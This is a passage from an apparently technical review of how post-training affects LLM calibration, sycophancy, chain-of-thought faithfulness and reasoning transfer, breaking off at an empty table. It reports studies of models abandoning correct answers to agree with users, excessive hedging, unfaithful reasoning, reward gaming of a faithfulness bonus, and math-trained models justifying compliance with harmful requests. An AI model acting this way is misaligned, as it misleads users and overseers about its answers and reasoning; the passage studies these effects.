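A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This matters for reasoning because low confidence can warn a user, or another program, that a step needs checking. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $N$ answers into bands $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

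$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, a gap of 15 points. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, a gap of 5 points. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by the number of answers, 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. A model can have zero calibration error if it reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but that confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong answers.

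According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU before post-training and significantly less so afterwards. This comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, although people often cite it as if it did. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examines the stages separately and reports that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, significantly harmed calibration, and that longer training made it worse. RLHF afterwards added little to the harm, and using LoRA reduced it.

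In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two options when neither was right, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An even split gives an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. GPT-3 scored 0.74, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model 0.50 and the RLHF model 0.62, so the SFT model was the most certain of the three. Entropy doesn't show whether that certainty is justified, but the scores suggest that SFT accounts for a large part of the models' overconfidence.

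Newer evidence is limited. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2. The base version was well calibrated, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording of the question. This comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that developers have largely stopped checking calibration. They found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

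Post-training can also make a model more likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a small Microsoft model that could rarely answer the questions in SimpleQA, a factual benchmark. The model declined more of them as post-training progressed. Its developers considered this an improvement, although the base model got a higher standard score on the benchmark by guessing.

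### Giving up a correct answer

RLHF can damage a model's ability to keep to a correct answer when the user disputes it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias among labelers can become a large one in the model.

Their analysis starts from the policy that would maximise the RLHF objective exactly. In the notation used earlier, where $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty, it is

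$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its earlier probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose a user wrongly disputes a correct answer, and the SFT model gives in 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). Labelers prefer replies that give in over replies that stand firm 55% of the time, perhaps because giving in sounds more gracious. The reward model learns to match this rate by scoring replies that give in higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of giving in by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so the model now gives in 65% of the time. If labelers had instead preferred the firm reply 55% of the time, the same training would have reduced the rate from 20% to 3%.

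Real training stops short of this optimum, so the example shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. But labelers could realistically have a bias this large. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe the responses using 23 features, then tested how well each feature predicted people's choices. No single feature shifted the chance that people would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

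Training can favour corrections even if labelers prefer the agreeable reply in most comparisons. With the usual reward model, the result depends on the average log-odds of labelers' choices. In a hypothetical set of ten pairs of replies to one prompt, labelers choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time in nine pairs, which adds 0.2 per pair. In the tenth, the error is so plain that they choose the agreeable reply only 5% of the time, which adds −2.9. The total is about −1.1, so the reward favours correction. This suggests that a few labelers who can confidently recognise an error could have a large effect.

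Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's error above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 responses to each that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had an SFT model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses scored higher and fell on the others. Training the model with PPO also made it more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

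Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants from 2023. After each answer they replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes also changed their answers, even when they had stated high confidence. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%. GPT-4 was the least affected. Sycophancy was widespread among these models, which are now long out of date, but the study didn't test their base versions, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy RLHF caused. When the researchers optimised responses against the preference model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

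Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel the labelers' bias. This is one of the few proposals for RLHF that target a single fault. But the penalty only stops training from making the fault worse, and the model would still endorse the false belief 20% of the time. The method also requires a detector for agreement, and training prompts on which someone knows that the user is wrong. The researchers prove that theirs is the smallest change that prevents the increase. They haven't tried it in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

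A reward model can learn to favor excessive hedging as well as agreement. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this excessive hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility. Although that preference was sensible, it seems to have weakened the model's ability to draw an obvious conclusion.

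### Biases from pretraining

Some of a tuned model's biases come from pretraining. The questions in TruthfulQA concern popular misconceptions, which are common in the web text used for pretraining. GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of the questions, the SFT model to 27%, and the RLHF model to 75%. About half of the SFT model's true answers contained no information, so a score for truth alone would have made it look much better. Similarly, GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test and improved a great deal after RLHF, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained the test questions. In these cases preference training reduced a bias from pretraining, probably because labelers could recognise the errors.

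Other biases seem to come from the conversational format itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. People also tend to favour their own judgments. The result is a little surprising because these models give in so easily when challenged, though in Sharma's tests, assistants also sometimes gave up correct answers they had said they were confident in.

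Sycophancy may come both from the model's behavior before RLHF and from RLHF itself. In Shapira's analysis, RLHF changes the chance that a model agrees with a user's false belief by an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that chance before RLHF. If the model never agrees beforehand, $p$ is zero and RLHF doesn't make it start agreeing.

### Better answers without better reasoning

A model's written reasoning may get worse even as training improves its answers, because the answers may not depend on that reasoning. A chain of thought is called faithful if its steps influence the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by altering the chain, for example by inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Larger,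 more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) ran similar tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after fine-tuning them on questions about medicine, common sense or mathematics. The training examples gave answers without reasoning, except in mathematics. This is SFT, not RLHF, but it shows what can happen when training ignores the reasoning. The GPT models' direct answers improved on most datasets. But all three models did worse on GSM8K than before fine-tuning when they had to reason first, and Llama declined most.

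To test faithfulness, Lobo and colleagues cut off the chain of thought after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked the model for an answer. If the answer is the same as with the full chain, the remaining steps probably had little influence. By this measure, Llama became less faithful after training on one of the medical datasets or on common sense. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly changed, though GPT-4 was often unfaithful before the training.

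In one of their examples, the fine-tuned Llama's reasoning broke down badly. Asked about a patient with a painful eye, it wrote step after step saying that the patient had blurry vision and pain and that this was serious. Cutting such a chain short can hardly change the answer, so part of the measured loss of faithfulness may reflect worse reasoning. The original Llama wasn't faithful here either. Its steps pointed to herpes simplex, one of the options, but it chose herpes zoster. The test can also make a model look unfaithful on easy questions, because a model that can answer at once doesn't need its later steps.

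Mendi and Bent (2026) give a clearer case in *Why2Speak*. They trained Qwen3-8B, which can either reason first or answer directly, to decide at each point in a group conversation whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They used SFT on the decision alone and measured macro-F1, which weights both decisions equally and is 1 for a perfect score.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
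|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After SFT on the decision | 0.620 | 0.367 |

The training produced the best direct classifier among the study's Qwen3-8B models but made that same model considerably worse when it reasoned. Before training, the reasoning seems to have helped determine the decision. A probe could barely predict the decision from the model's activations before it began to reason, but could do so almost perfectly afterwards. When the trained model answered directly, the probe could read the decision as soon as the prompt ended. The study used synthetic conversations, and its reported error rates imply that only 38 of the 400 test moments called for the assistant to speak, so small differences are unreliable. But a larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.713 when answering directly and 0.562 when reasoning.

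Mendi and Bent also tried to train the model without losing its reasoning. In one attempt, they kept the model's own reasoning chains in the training examples, using only those that had led to the right decision, but trained only on the decision that followed. The model kept reasoning but did not improve. GRPO didn't help either, partly because the model often made the same wrong decision in all eight samples, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

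Training on the written reasoning itself also carries risks. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model's written reasoning changed what the model said more than what it did. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning for faithfulness made a model's reasoning more faithful on TruthfulQA but lowered its accuracy by about 20%.

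### Rewarding the steps

These methods may be too coarse because they score only whole answers. Process supervision scores each step, so in principle it could penalize one bad inference without penalizing the good ones.

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 models on grade-school mathematics with rewards for correct answers, not for human preferences. Their simplest method was expert iteration, in which the model writes 96 answers to each question, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and SFT on the rest produces the next model. They compared this with PPO, with and without rewards for individual steps. These are the results on GSM8K, in percent, for models that began with SFT.

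| Training | Accuracy, 7B model | Accuracy, 13B model | Pass@96, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41 | 48 | 72 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 |
| PPO, final answer only | 44 | 51 | 77 |
| PPO, steps compared with a model solution | 43 | 50 | 71 |
| PPO, learned scorer, final answer only | 46 | 51 | 79 |
| PPO, learned scorer, every step | 46 | 51 | 76 |

Rewarding steps did not improve accuracy and lowered pass@96. Havrilla and colleagues think that comparing steps with a reference solution pushed the model to copy it, which would discourage equally valid alternatives. The learned scorer helped PPO slightly, but scoring every step did not help more. They think the main obstacle was that the models hardly explored beyond the kinds of solution they could already produce, whatever the reward. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) similarly describes later experiments with weak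 or random rewards as bringing out ways of reasoning already established in pretraining.

The source of the reward may matter more than the algorithm. Havrilla and colleagues note that earlier RLHF studies found PPO better than methods like expert iteration at satisfying human preferences. They suggest that PPO's limits on how far the model drifts during training are more valuable when the reward model is unreliable than when a program can check the answer.

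The experiment only partly tests process supervision, because nobody judged whether each step was valid. The scorer learned only to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer. The paper also mentions WizardMath, whose developers used step-by-step scores derived from GPT-4's feedback. WizardMath reached 55% and 64% on GSM8K with models of the same sizes, well above the results in the table. But its training data also differed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the step scores alone.

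Phi-4's developers used a more precise method that didn't need a learned scorer. They had the model complete a partial solution many times to estimate its chance of success, and looked for single tokens that changed this chance sharply. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the helpful token over the harmful one. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes this as a kind of automated process supervision.

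Rewards meant to make reasoning more faithful can also fail. Mendi and Bent gave the model a bonus when finishing its chain led to a different decision from cutting it short, but its reasoning didn't become more faithful. Replacing the end of a chain with meaningless filler changed even more decisions than removing it, so a model could earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a chain rather than its content.

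Success rates are also an imperfect guide to whether a reasoning step is valid. In the aneurysm example, a model that sees no bleeding on a scan and concludes that the patient has no aneurysm will usually be right, so a scorer trained to predict success would approve the step. A human judge could reject it only if they remembered that an aneurysm may show up as swelling instead.

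## Does training on one kind of reasoning help or harm the others?

Much reasoning training uses mathematics, largely because programs can check the answers, but most people use language models for other things. Researchers call a change in performance on untrained tasks "transfer", and it can be positive or negative. Transfer also matters when fixing a single weakness. A method that improves algebra but damages coding will probably also have side effects when used to correct how a model applies one rule of inference.

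### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 open models that developers had trained for reasoning. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups of four. One group covered mathematics, another covered other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine), and the last covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group $g$, they averaged the model's relative gains over the model it started from:

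$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b}\left(\frac{s'_b}{s_b} - 1\right), \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \cdot \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

The sum runs over the $n_g$ benchmarks in the group, and $s_b$ and $s'_b$ are the scores on benchmark $b$ before and after training. TI is the "transferability index". If a model's mathematics scores rose by 40% on average and its other reasoning scores by 20%, its index for other reasoning is 50. If its mathematics scores rose and the others fell, the index is negative.

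Huan and colleagues list the index for nine SFT models and six RL models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, from −3 to −166, and five of the six RL models had a positive one, from 11 to 105. On other reasoning tasks, the index was positive for every model except one trained with SFT.

RL's apparent advantage may partly reflect the models' different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from a version that already followed instructions, while all six RL models started from base models. On such tests, a model that already follows instructions has more room to get worse than a base model, which has more room to improve.

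The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on long chain-of-thought solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. They trained the other with RL, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Group | Test | Base model | SFT | RL |
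|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| | HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Little reasoning | CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
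| | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| | HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved all 12 scores, while SFT improved five and lowered seven. The gap between the two methods was small in mathematics, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the methods nearly equal.

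The paper gives the RL model an average of 60.0 on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0, compared with 45.3 for SFT. The index is also sensitive to low starting scores. By the formula above, the index for other reasoning is 86 for SFT and 84 for RL (the paper gives 69 and 80). This apparent similarity in transfer is almost entirely due to ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that even a small improvement is a large relative change. Without ACPBench, the average relative change on the other three tests is about −1% for SFT and +26% for RL. A small gain in mathematics can also distort the index. Another SFT model, trained on solutions without long chains of thought, has an index of 742 for other reasoning, mainly because it barely improved at mathematics.

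Some of the losses from SFT may also come from answers in the wrong format. HaluEval asks models to tell factual content from false content, so random guesses should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model mostly failed to give an answer that the scoring program recognised. A token-level analysis fits this explanation. The researchers checked which tokens in each trained model's answers the base model would have ranked differently. When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model produced 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model produced 14. The SFT model had apparently learned to deliberate even over simple requests.

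Huan and colleagues argue that RL transfers better than SFT because it changes the model's internal representations less. Their measurements support this for mathematics, where activations shifted by an average of 8.5 for RL and 19.2 for SFT. But on tasks that need little reasoning, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the scores differed most on those tasks.

### Transfer by skill

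A benchmark for coding or science still mixes many abilities. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, tried to separate them by writing questions that each rely mainly on one of five skills:

| Skill | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Carry out arithmetic or algebra | Find the second-largest prime factor of 49,766 |
| Enumeration | List every case that meets the conditions | Count the ways to distribute eight letters, some identical, among three boxes |
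| Simulation | Follow a process step by step | Replace each number on a board with the number of divisors of that number plus 3, once a minute for a day |
| Fact retrieval | Recall a theorem, law or definition and use it | Find the distance between two points along the surface of a sphere |
| Diagnostic checking | Find and correct an error | Repair a solution into which the researchers have put a mistake |

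They paired each of these skills with four domains (mathematics, science, coding and tasks that need little reasoning), using 50 to 200 questions for each combination. They compared base models with versions trained by SFT and GRPO.

The SFT models' results varied more across the five skills than the RL models' did. In mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter SFT model scored about three times as high as its base model on diagnostic checking, but lower than the base model on enumeration and simulation. The 14-billion-parameter SFT model fell below its base model on calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. A smaller RL model, tracked during training, improved on all five skills, though in mathematics it gained less on enumeration and fact retrieval than on the others.

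After SFT on short solutions, the model did well on calculation but lagged on simulation, enumeration and diagnostic checking. SFT on long chains of thought made its performance more even across these skills, particularly in physics, which was not in the training data. Bai and colleagues think that the longer examples teach the model how to reason rather than only what to answer. Neither SFT nor RL on mathematics helped much on tasks that need little reasoning.

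These results suggest that SFT can worsen a weakness, such as poor enumeration, that someone might use it to fix. But the evidence is weaker than the number of skills and domains implies. Bai and colleagues present the main results as radar plots, which show each skill as a spoke and join the scores into a shape, and they describe SFT's shapes as jagged and RL's as rounded. The five sets of questions may not be equally hard, so each skill's change from the base model matters more than how rounded the shape is, and the plots show those changes without exact figures. With 50 to 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 to 7 points, so some of the smaller dips could be noise.

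The large gain in diagnostic checking may partly reflect a change in writing style. To score a point, a model had to give the correct answer and visibly check its work, for example by writing "wait" or "let's recheck". SFT on long chains of thought teaches models to write such phrases. However, the paper's appendix describes scoring based only on the final answer, so it isn't clear how much the phrases counted.

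The study also doesn't independently confirm the findings of Huan and colleagues. Its 14-billion-parameter models are the ones Huan and colleagues released, and its smaller models follow the same recipe, with the same 47,000 problems, about one and a half passes through the data for SFT, and 140 steps of GRPO. If that recipe suits RL better than SFT, the results of both studies would reflect that.

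### "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summarized the contrast in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a 4, a 5, a 7 and a jack, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 works under the training rule, but the new rule requires a different solution, such as (11 − 7) × 5 + 4. In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It learns to answer with compass directions and then has to use "left" and "right".

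The table gives the scores under the changed rules. The card game scores are the percentage of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

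The navigation score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, more likely because the model kept naming compass directions when the instructions asked for left and right than because it lost the ability to navigate. Ignoring a rule in the prompt is still a serious failure, but it concerns the form of the answer more than spatial reasoning. Chu and colleagues also found that RL depended on an initial round of SFT, which made the model's output regular enough to score.

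Several later studies suggest that SFT does badly under particular conditions. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as Huan and colleagues on the same teacher's solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics, small gains elsewhere and losses in following instructions. Over eight passes, however, scores outside mathematics typically dipped at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's.

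Answer length helps explain the dip. Answers grew much longer early in training, when the model often explored unproductive paths, and became shorter as accuracy recovered. The model seems to have learned to imitate the style of reasoning before it learned to reason well. Huan and colleagues stopped training after one and a half passes through the data, so they may have tested their SFT model near its worst point.

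Training repeatedly on a small set of problems worked better than training once on a larger set. With the number and size of updates held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA and 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.8% and 48.0% for one pass through 20,000 problems. But training too long can lower scores. With 16 passes and a constant, high learning rate, they fell broadly, even in mathematics.

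The training data made a large difference as well. These are results for Qwen3-14B-Base after eight passes, in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Coding | GPQA | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics with long chains of thought | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 72.8 |
| The same, without the chains of thought | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
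| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 | 62.7 |
| Countdown, with long chains of thought | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 72.3 |

Countdown is a toy arithmetic game, similar to the card game above. Training on it nearly tripled the AIME score and also helped with coding and science, so the gains probably didn't come from knowledge of mathematics. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Training on poor solutions, however, lowered the coding score by 17 points.

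The strength of the model also mattered. Weaker models trained on the same long chains of thought gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to write longer answers. The table shows that SFT on mathematics alone can improve other kinds of reasoning, which the slogan seems to rule out. It doesn't show that SFT is better than RL, because it compares SFT only with the base model.

Models that take both images and text give a more even comparison. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and GRPO on four such models, using training data from the same source. On visual mathematics problems, SFT beat GRPO by about two points in the three weaker models, and GRPO beat SFT by 0.6 points in the strongest. Weak models produce too few successes for GRPO to learn from. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000, though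 GRPO kept improving with more data while SFT levelled off.

On visual tasks that need little reasoning, SFT and RL differed by only about two points on average, and neither was consistently better. Every combination of the two lowered the strongest model's average, from 69.3% to between 65.8% and 67.5%, so RL doesn't reliably protect other abilities. During GRPO, the reward kept rising after accuracy on some held-out mathematics tests had begun to fall, which made it a poor guide to performance outside the training tasks.

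The vision-language study attributes SFT's good transfer to its training solutions, which came from models of the same family as the trained model. Solutions from a different source caused larger losses. This fits a common explanation of RL's advantage, that RL changes a model less because it trains the model on its own answers. But Huan and colleagues also used a teacher from the same family, and their SFT model still had large losses. A base model seldom writes long deliberations, so even chains of thought from a model in the same family may differ from what it usually writes. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which also studies vision-language models, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap with RL.

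In their survey of SFT for reasoning, Yu and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from SFT itself. They list long chains of thought, sufficient training, good data and a strong base model among the conditions that help. They also cite a study in which SFT with varied prompts generalised better than RL. Their conclusion seems the best reading of the evidence so far. RL was less likely than SFT to cause large losses in the recipes researchers compared, but SFT's losses depended heavily on how it was done.

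### RL after damaging SFT

Developers usually apply RL after SFT, so it matters whether RL can undo the damage. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game experiment and tested the model throughout training. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data, and here refers to hands played under the changed rules.

The Llama model had learned the answer format by the 50th checkpoint (saved version). Its accuracy under the changed rules kept rising until checkpoint 140 and then declined, while its accuracy on new hands under the training rules kept improving. This differs from ordinary overfitting, and the usual warning sign, a rising loss on held-out examples of the training task, never appeared.

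RL from a later checkpoint restored much of the accuracy lost during SFT but did not exceed the earlier peak. Chu and colleagues had compared the model after RL with the model at the end of SFT, when its accuracy had already declined, so on this account RL mostly repaired damage from SFT.

The peak is a generous standard, though, because the researchers found it by testing many checkpoints under the changed rules, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. Developers can't run such tests for rules they haven't anticipated. RL recovered much of the ability without anyone choosing the right checkpoint. Jin and colleagues therefore compare RL to techniques that limit overfitting automatically.

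The recovery worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. The researchers attribute this to the balance between successes and failures. In their experiments, it worked when the model solved roughly 40–80% of hands under the training rules. They also suggest that RL helps in this game because the checker accepts every correct solution. Many hands have several, but SFT rewards only the one in the training example and lowers the probability of the others.

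Jin and colleagues found a decline, the reverse of the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw. The survey suggests that the difference may come from the tasks. The card game also has a narrow rule to learn, while long mathematical solutions contain methods that are useful in other tasks. In either case, testing at a single point in training can be misleading.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, deliberately damaged a model by training it on solutions that contained errors. They identified six common errors in the answers of OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, such as using the wrong operation, forgetting a step and making an arithmetic mistake. They put these errors into worked solutions to GSM8K problems and carried each one through the rest of the solution. They produced 360 corrupted training sets by varying the type and position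 of the error, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the answer or both were wrong, and compared these sets with the original.

After SFT, pass@2 was 43.6% when the training solutions were correct and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupted. GRPO on the ordinary GSM8K problems then raised pass@2 to about 60%, whatever the corruption. The worst corrupted set lowered pass@2 by 43.6 points after SFT alone but by only 1.8 points after GRPO. Accuracy after SFT did not predict accuracy after GRPO at all.

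The model did best when it learned almost nothing about the problems from SFT. In one run, the researchers trained it on eight three-line examples of wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, its pass@2 was 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when SFT used correct solutions and 35.0% without SFT. They conclude that the model mainly learns the form of an answer from SFT and finds the reasoning that works during RL, and that too much SFT may restrict the search. The exact ranking is less certain, because eight examples of correct sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training data than correct ones, so results may vary by several points between runs.

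This is one of the more encouraging results for repairing a specific fault, because the researchers had planted known errors and GRPO corrected them without information about what they were. But those errors usually led to wrong answers, so the reward penalized them directly. The faulty inference about aneurysms usually leads to the right answer, so the reward would penalize it less often. The experiment also tested only one small model, and only on GSM8K, so it doesn't show whether the model's other abilities recovered.

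### Side effects of training on clean problems

Most training problems contain exactly the information needed to solve them, so they may not prepare a model for real requests, which often include irrelevant, misleading or mistaken material. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use tools, found that in most of its scenarios, reasoning models were less robust to such noise than models that don't reason first. The reasoning models often invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible instead of filtering it out. The researchers attribute this to training data from which developers had removed the noise.

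That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two groups of models differ in more than their training data. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also reports that reasoning models are highly fragile when their context contains distractions. It didn't test base models or models with instruction tuning alone, so it can't show whether reasoning training caused the problem or just failed to fix it. It found that rewards that take the model's rationale into account made models considerably more robust.

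Noise can also come from the model's own earlier mistakes. *DenoiseRL* (2026) trains a model to recover from them by starting its answer with part of a weaker model's failed solution. The question stays the same, and the model is rewarded if it still reaches the correct answer. The method measures how harmful an opening is, or its intensity, by how much it lowers the expected reward. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time from scratch but 35% of the time after a certain opening, that opening has an intensity of 0.25. Ordinary RL rewards recovery only when the model happens to make a mistake and then corrects it, whereas this method trains recovery in every attempt that begins with a failed solution. It targets this one ability by changing where the answer starts, without changing the reward.

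Training on reasoning can raise or lower a model's helpfulness. Ren and colleagues used a reward model to score answers to open-ended requests. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions with long chains of thought raised its average score from 0.53 to 1.42, while training it on the same solutions without the chains of thought raised the score to 2.11. Training on NuminaMath lowered it to −0.45. The long chains of thought therefore seem to have limited the gain in helpfulness, while NuminaMath's poor data caused a loss.

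Safety got worse even when reasoning improved. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long chains of thought made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training data contained only mathematics. The models' reasoning included justifications for answering, for instance that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much less after SFT on the same solutions without the chains of thought, which suggests that the style of reasoning, not the mathematics, caused the decline.

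## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Misra and colleagues planted errors in a small model, and GRPO removed them. But the damaged model still got some answers right, so RL may only have made its correct reasoning more frequent. If that is all RL can do, it can fully repair a model that lists all the cases correctly in one attempt out of twenty, by making that attempt the usual one, but it can't help a model that never lists them correctly.

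Researchers call the weaker effect "sharpening", because training concentrates probability on answers the model already gave.

### When the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that RL sharpens existing abilities rather than adding new ones. The study compared models before and after RL on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used six benchmarks and base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In coding and visual reasoning, RL had started from models that already followed instructions. The researchers sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem and counted a problem as solvable if any of them was correct.

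The RL models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per question (pass@128). The base models were prompted without worked examples, which probably lowered their scores, so generous prompting does not explain their lead.

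RL can raise a model's pass@1 score while lowering its pass@k score at larger k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves seven of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other three. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 63%. But at pass@12 the base model scores 72% and the RL model 70%, and at pass@64 the base model scores almost 100% while the RL model still scores 70%.

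In two tests, models solved fewer problems after reinforcement learning (RL) than before it. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of coding problems, the RL model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, and missed four that its starting model had solved.

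Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The table gives the scores in percent.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
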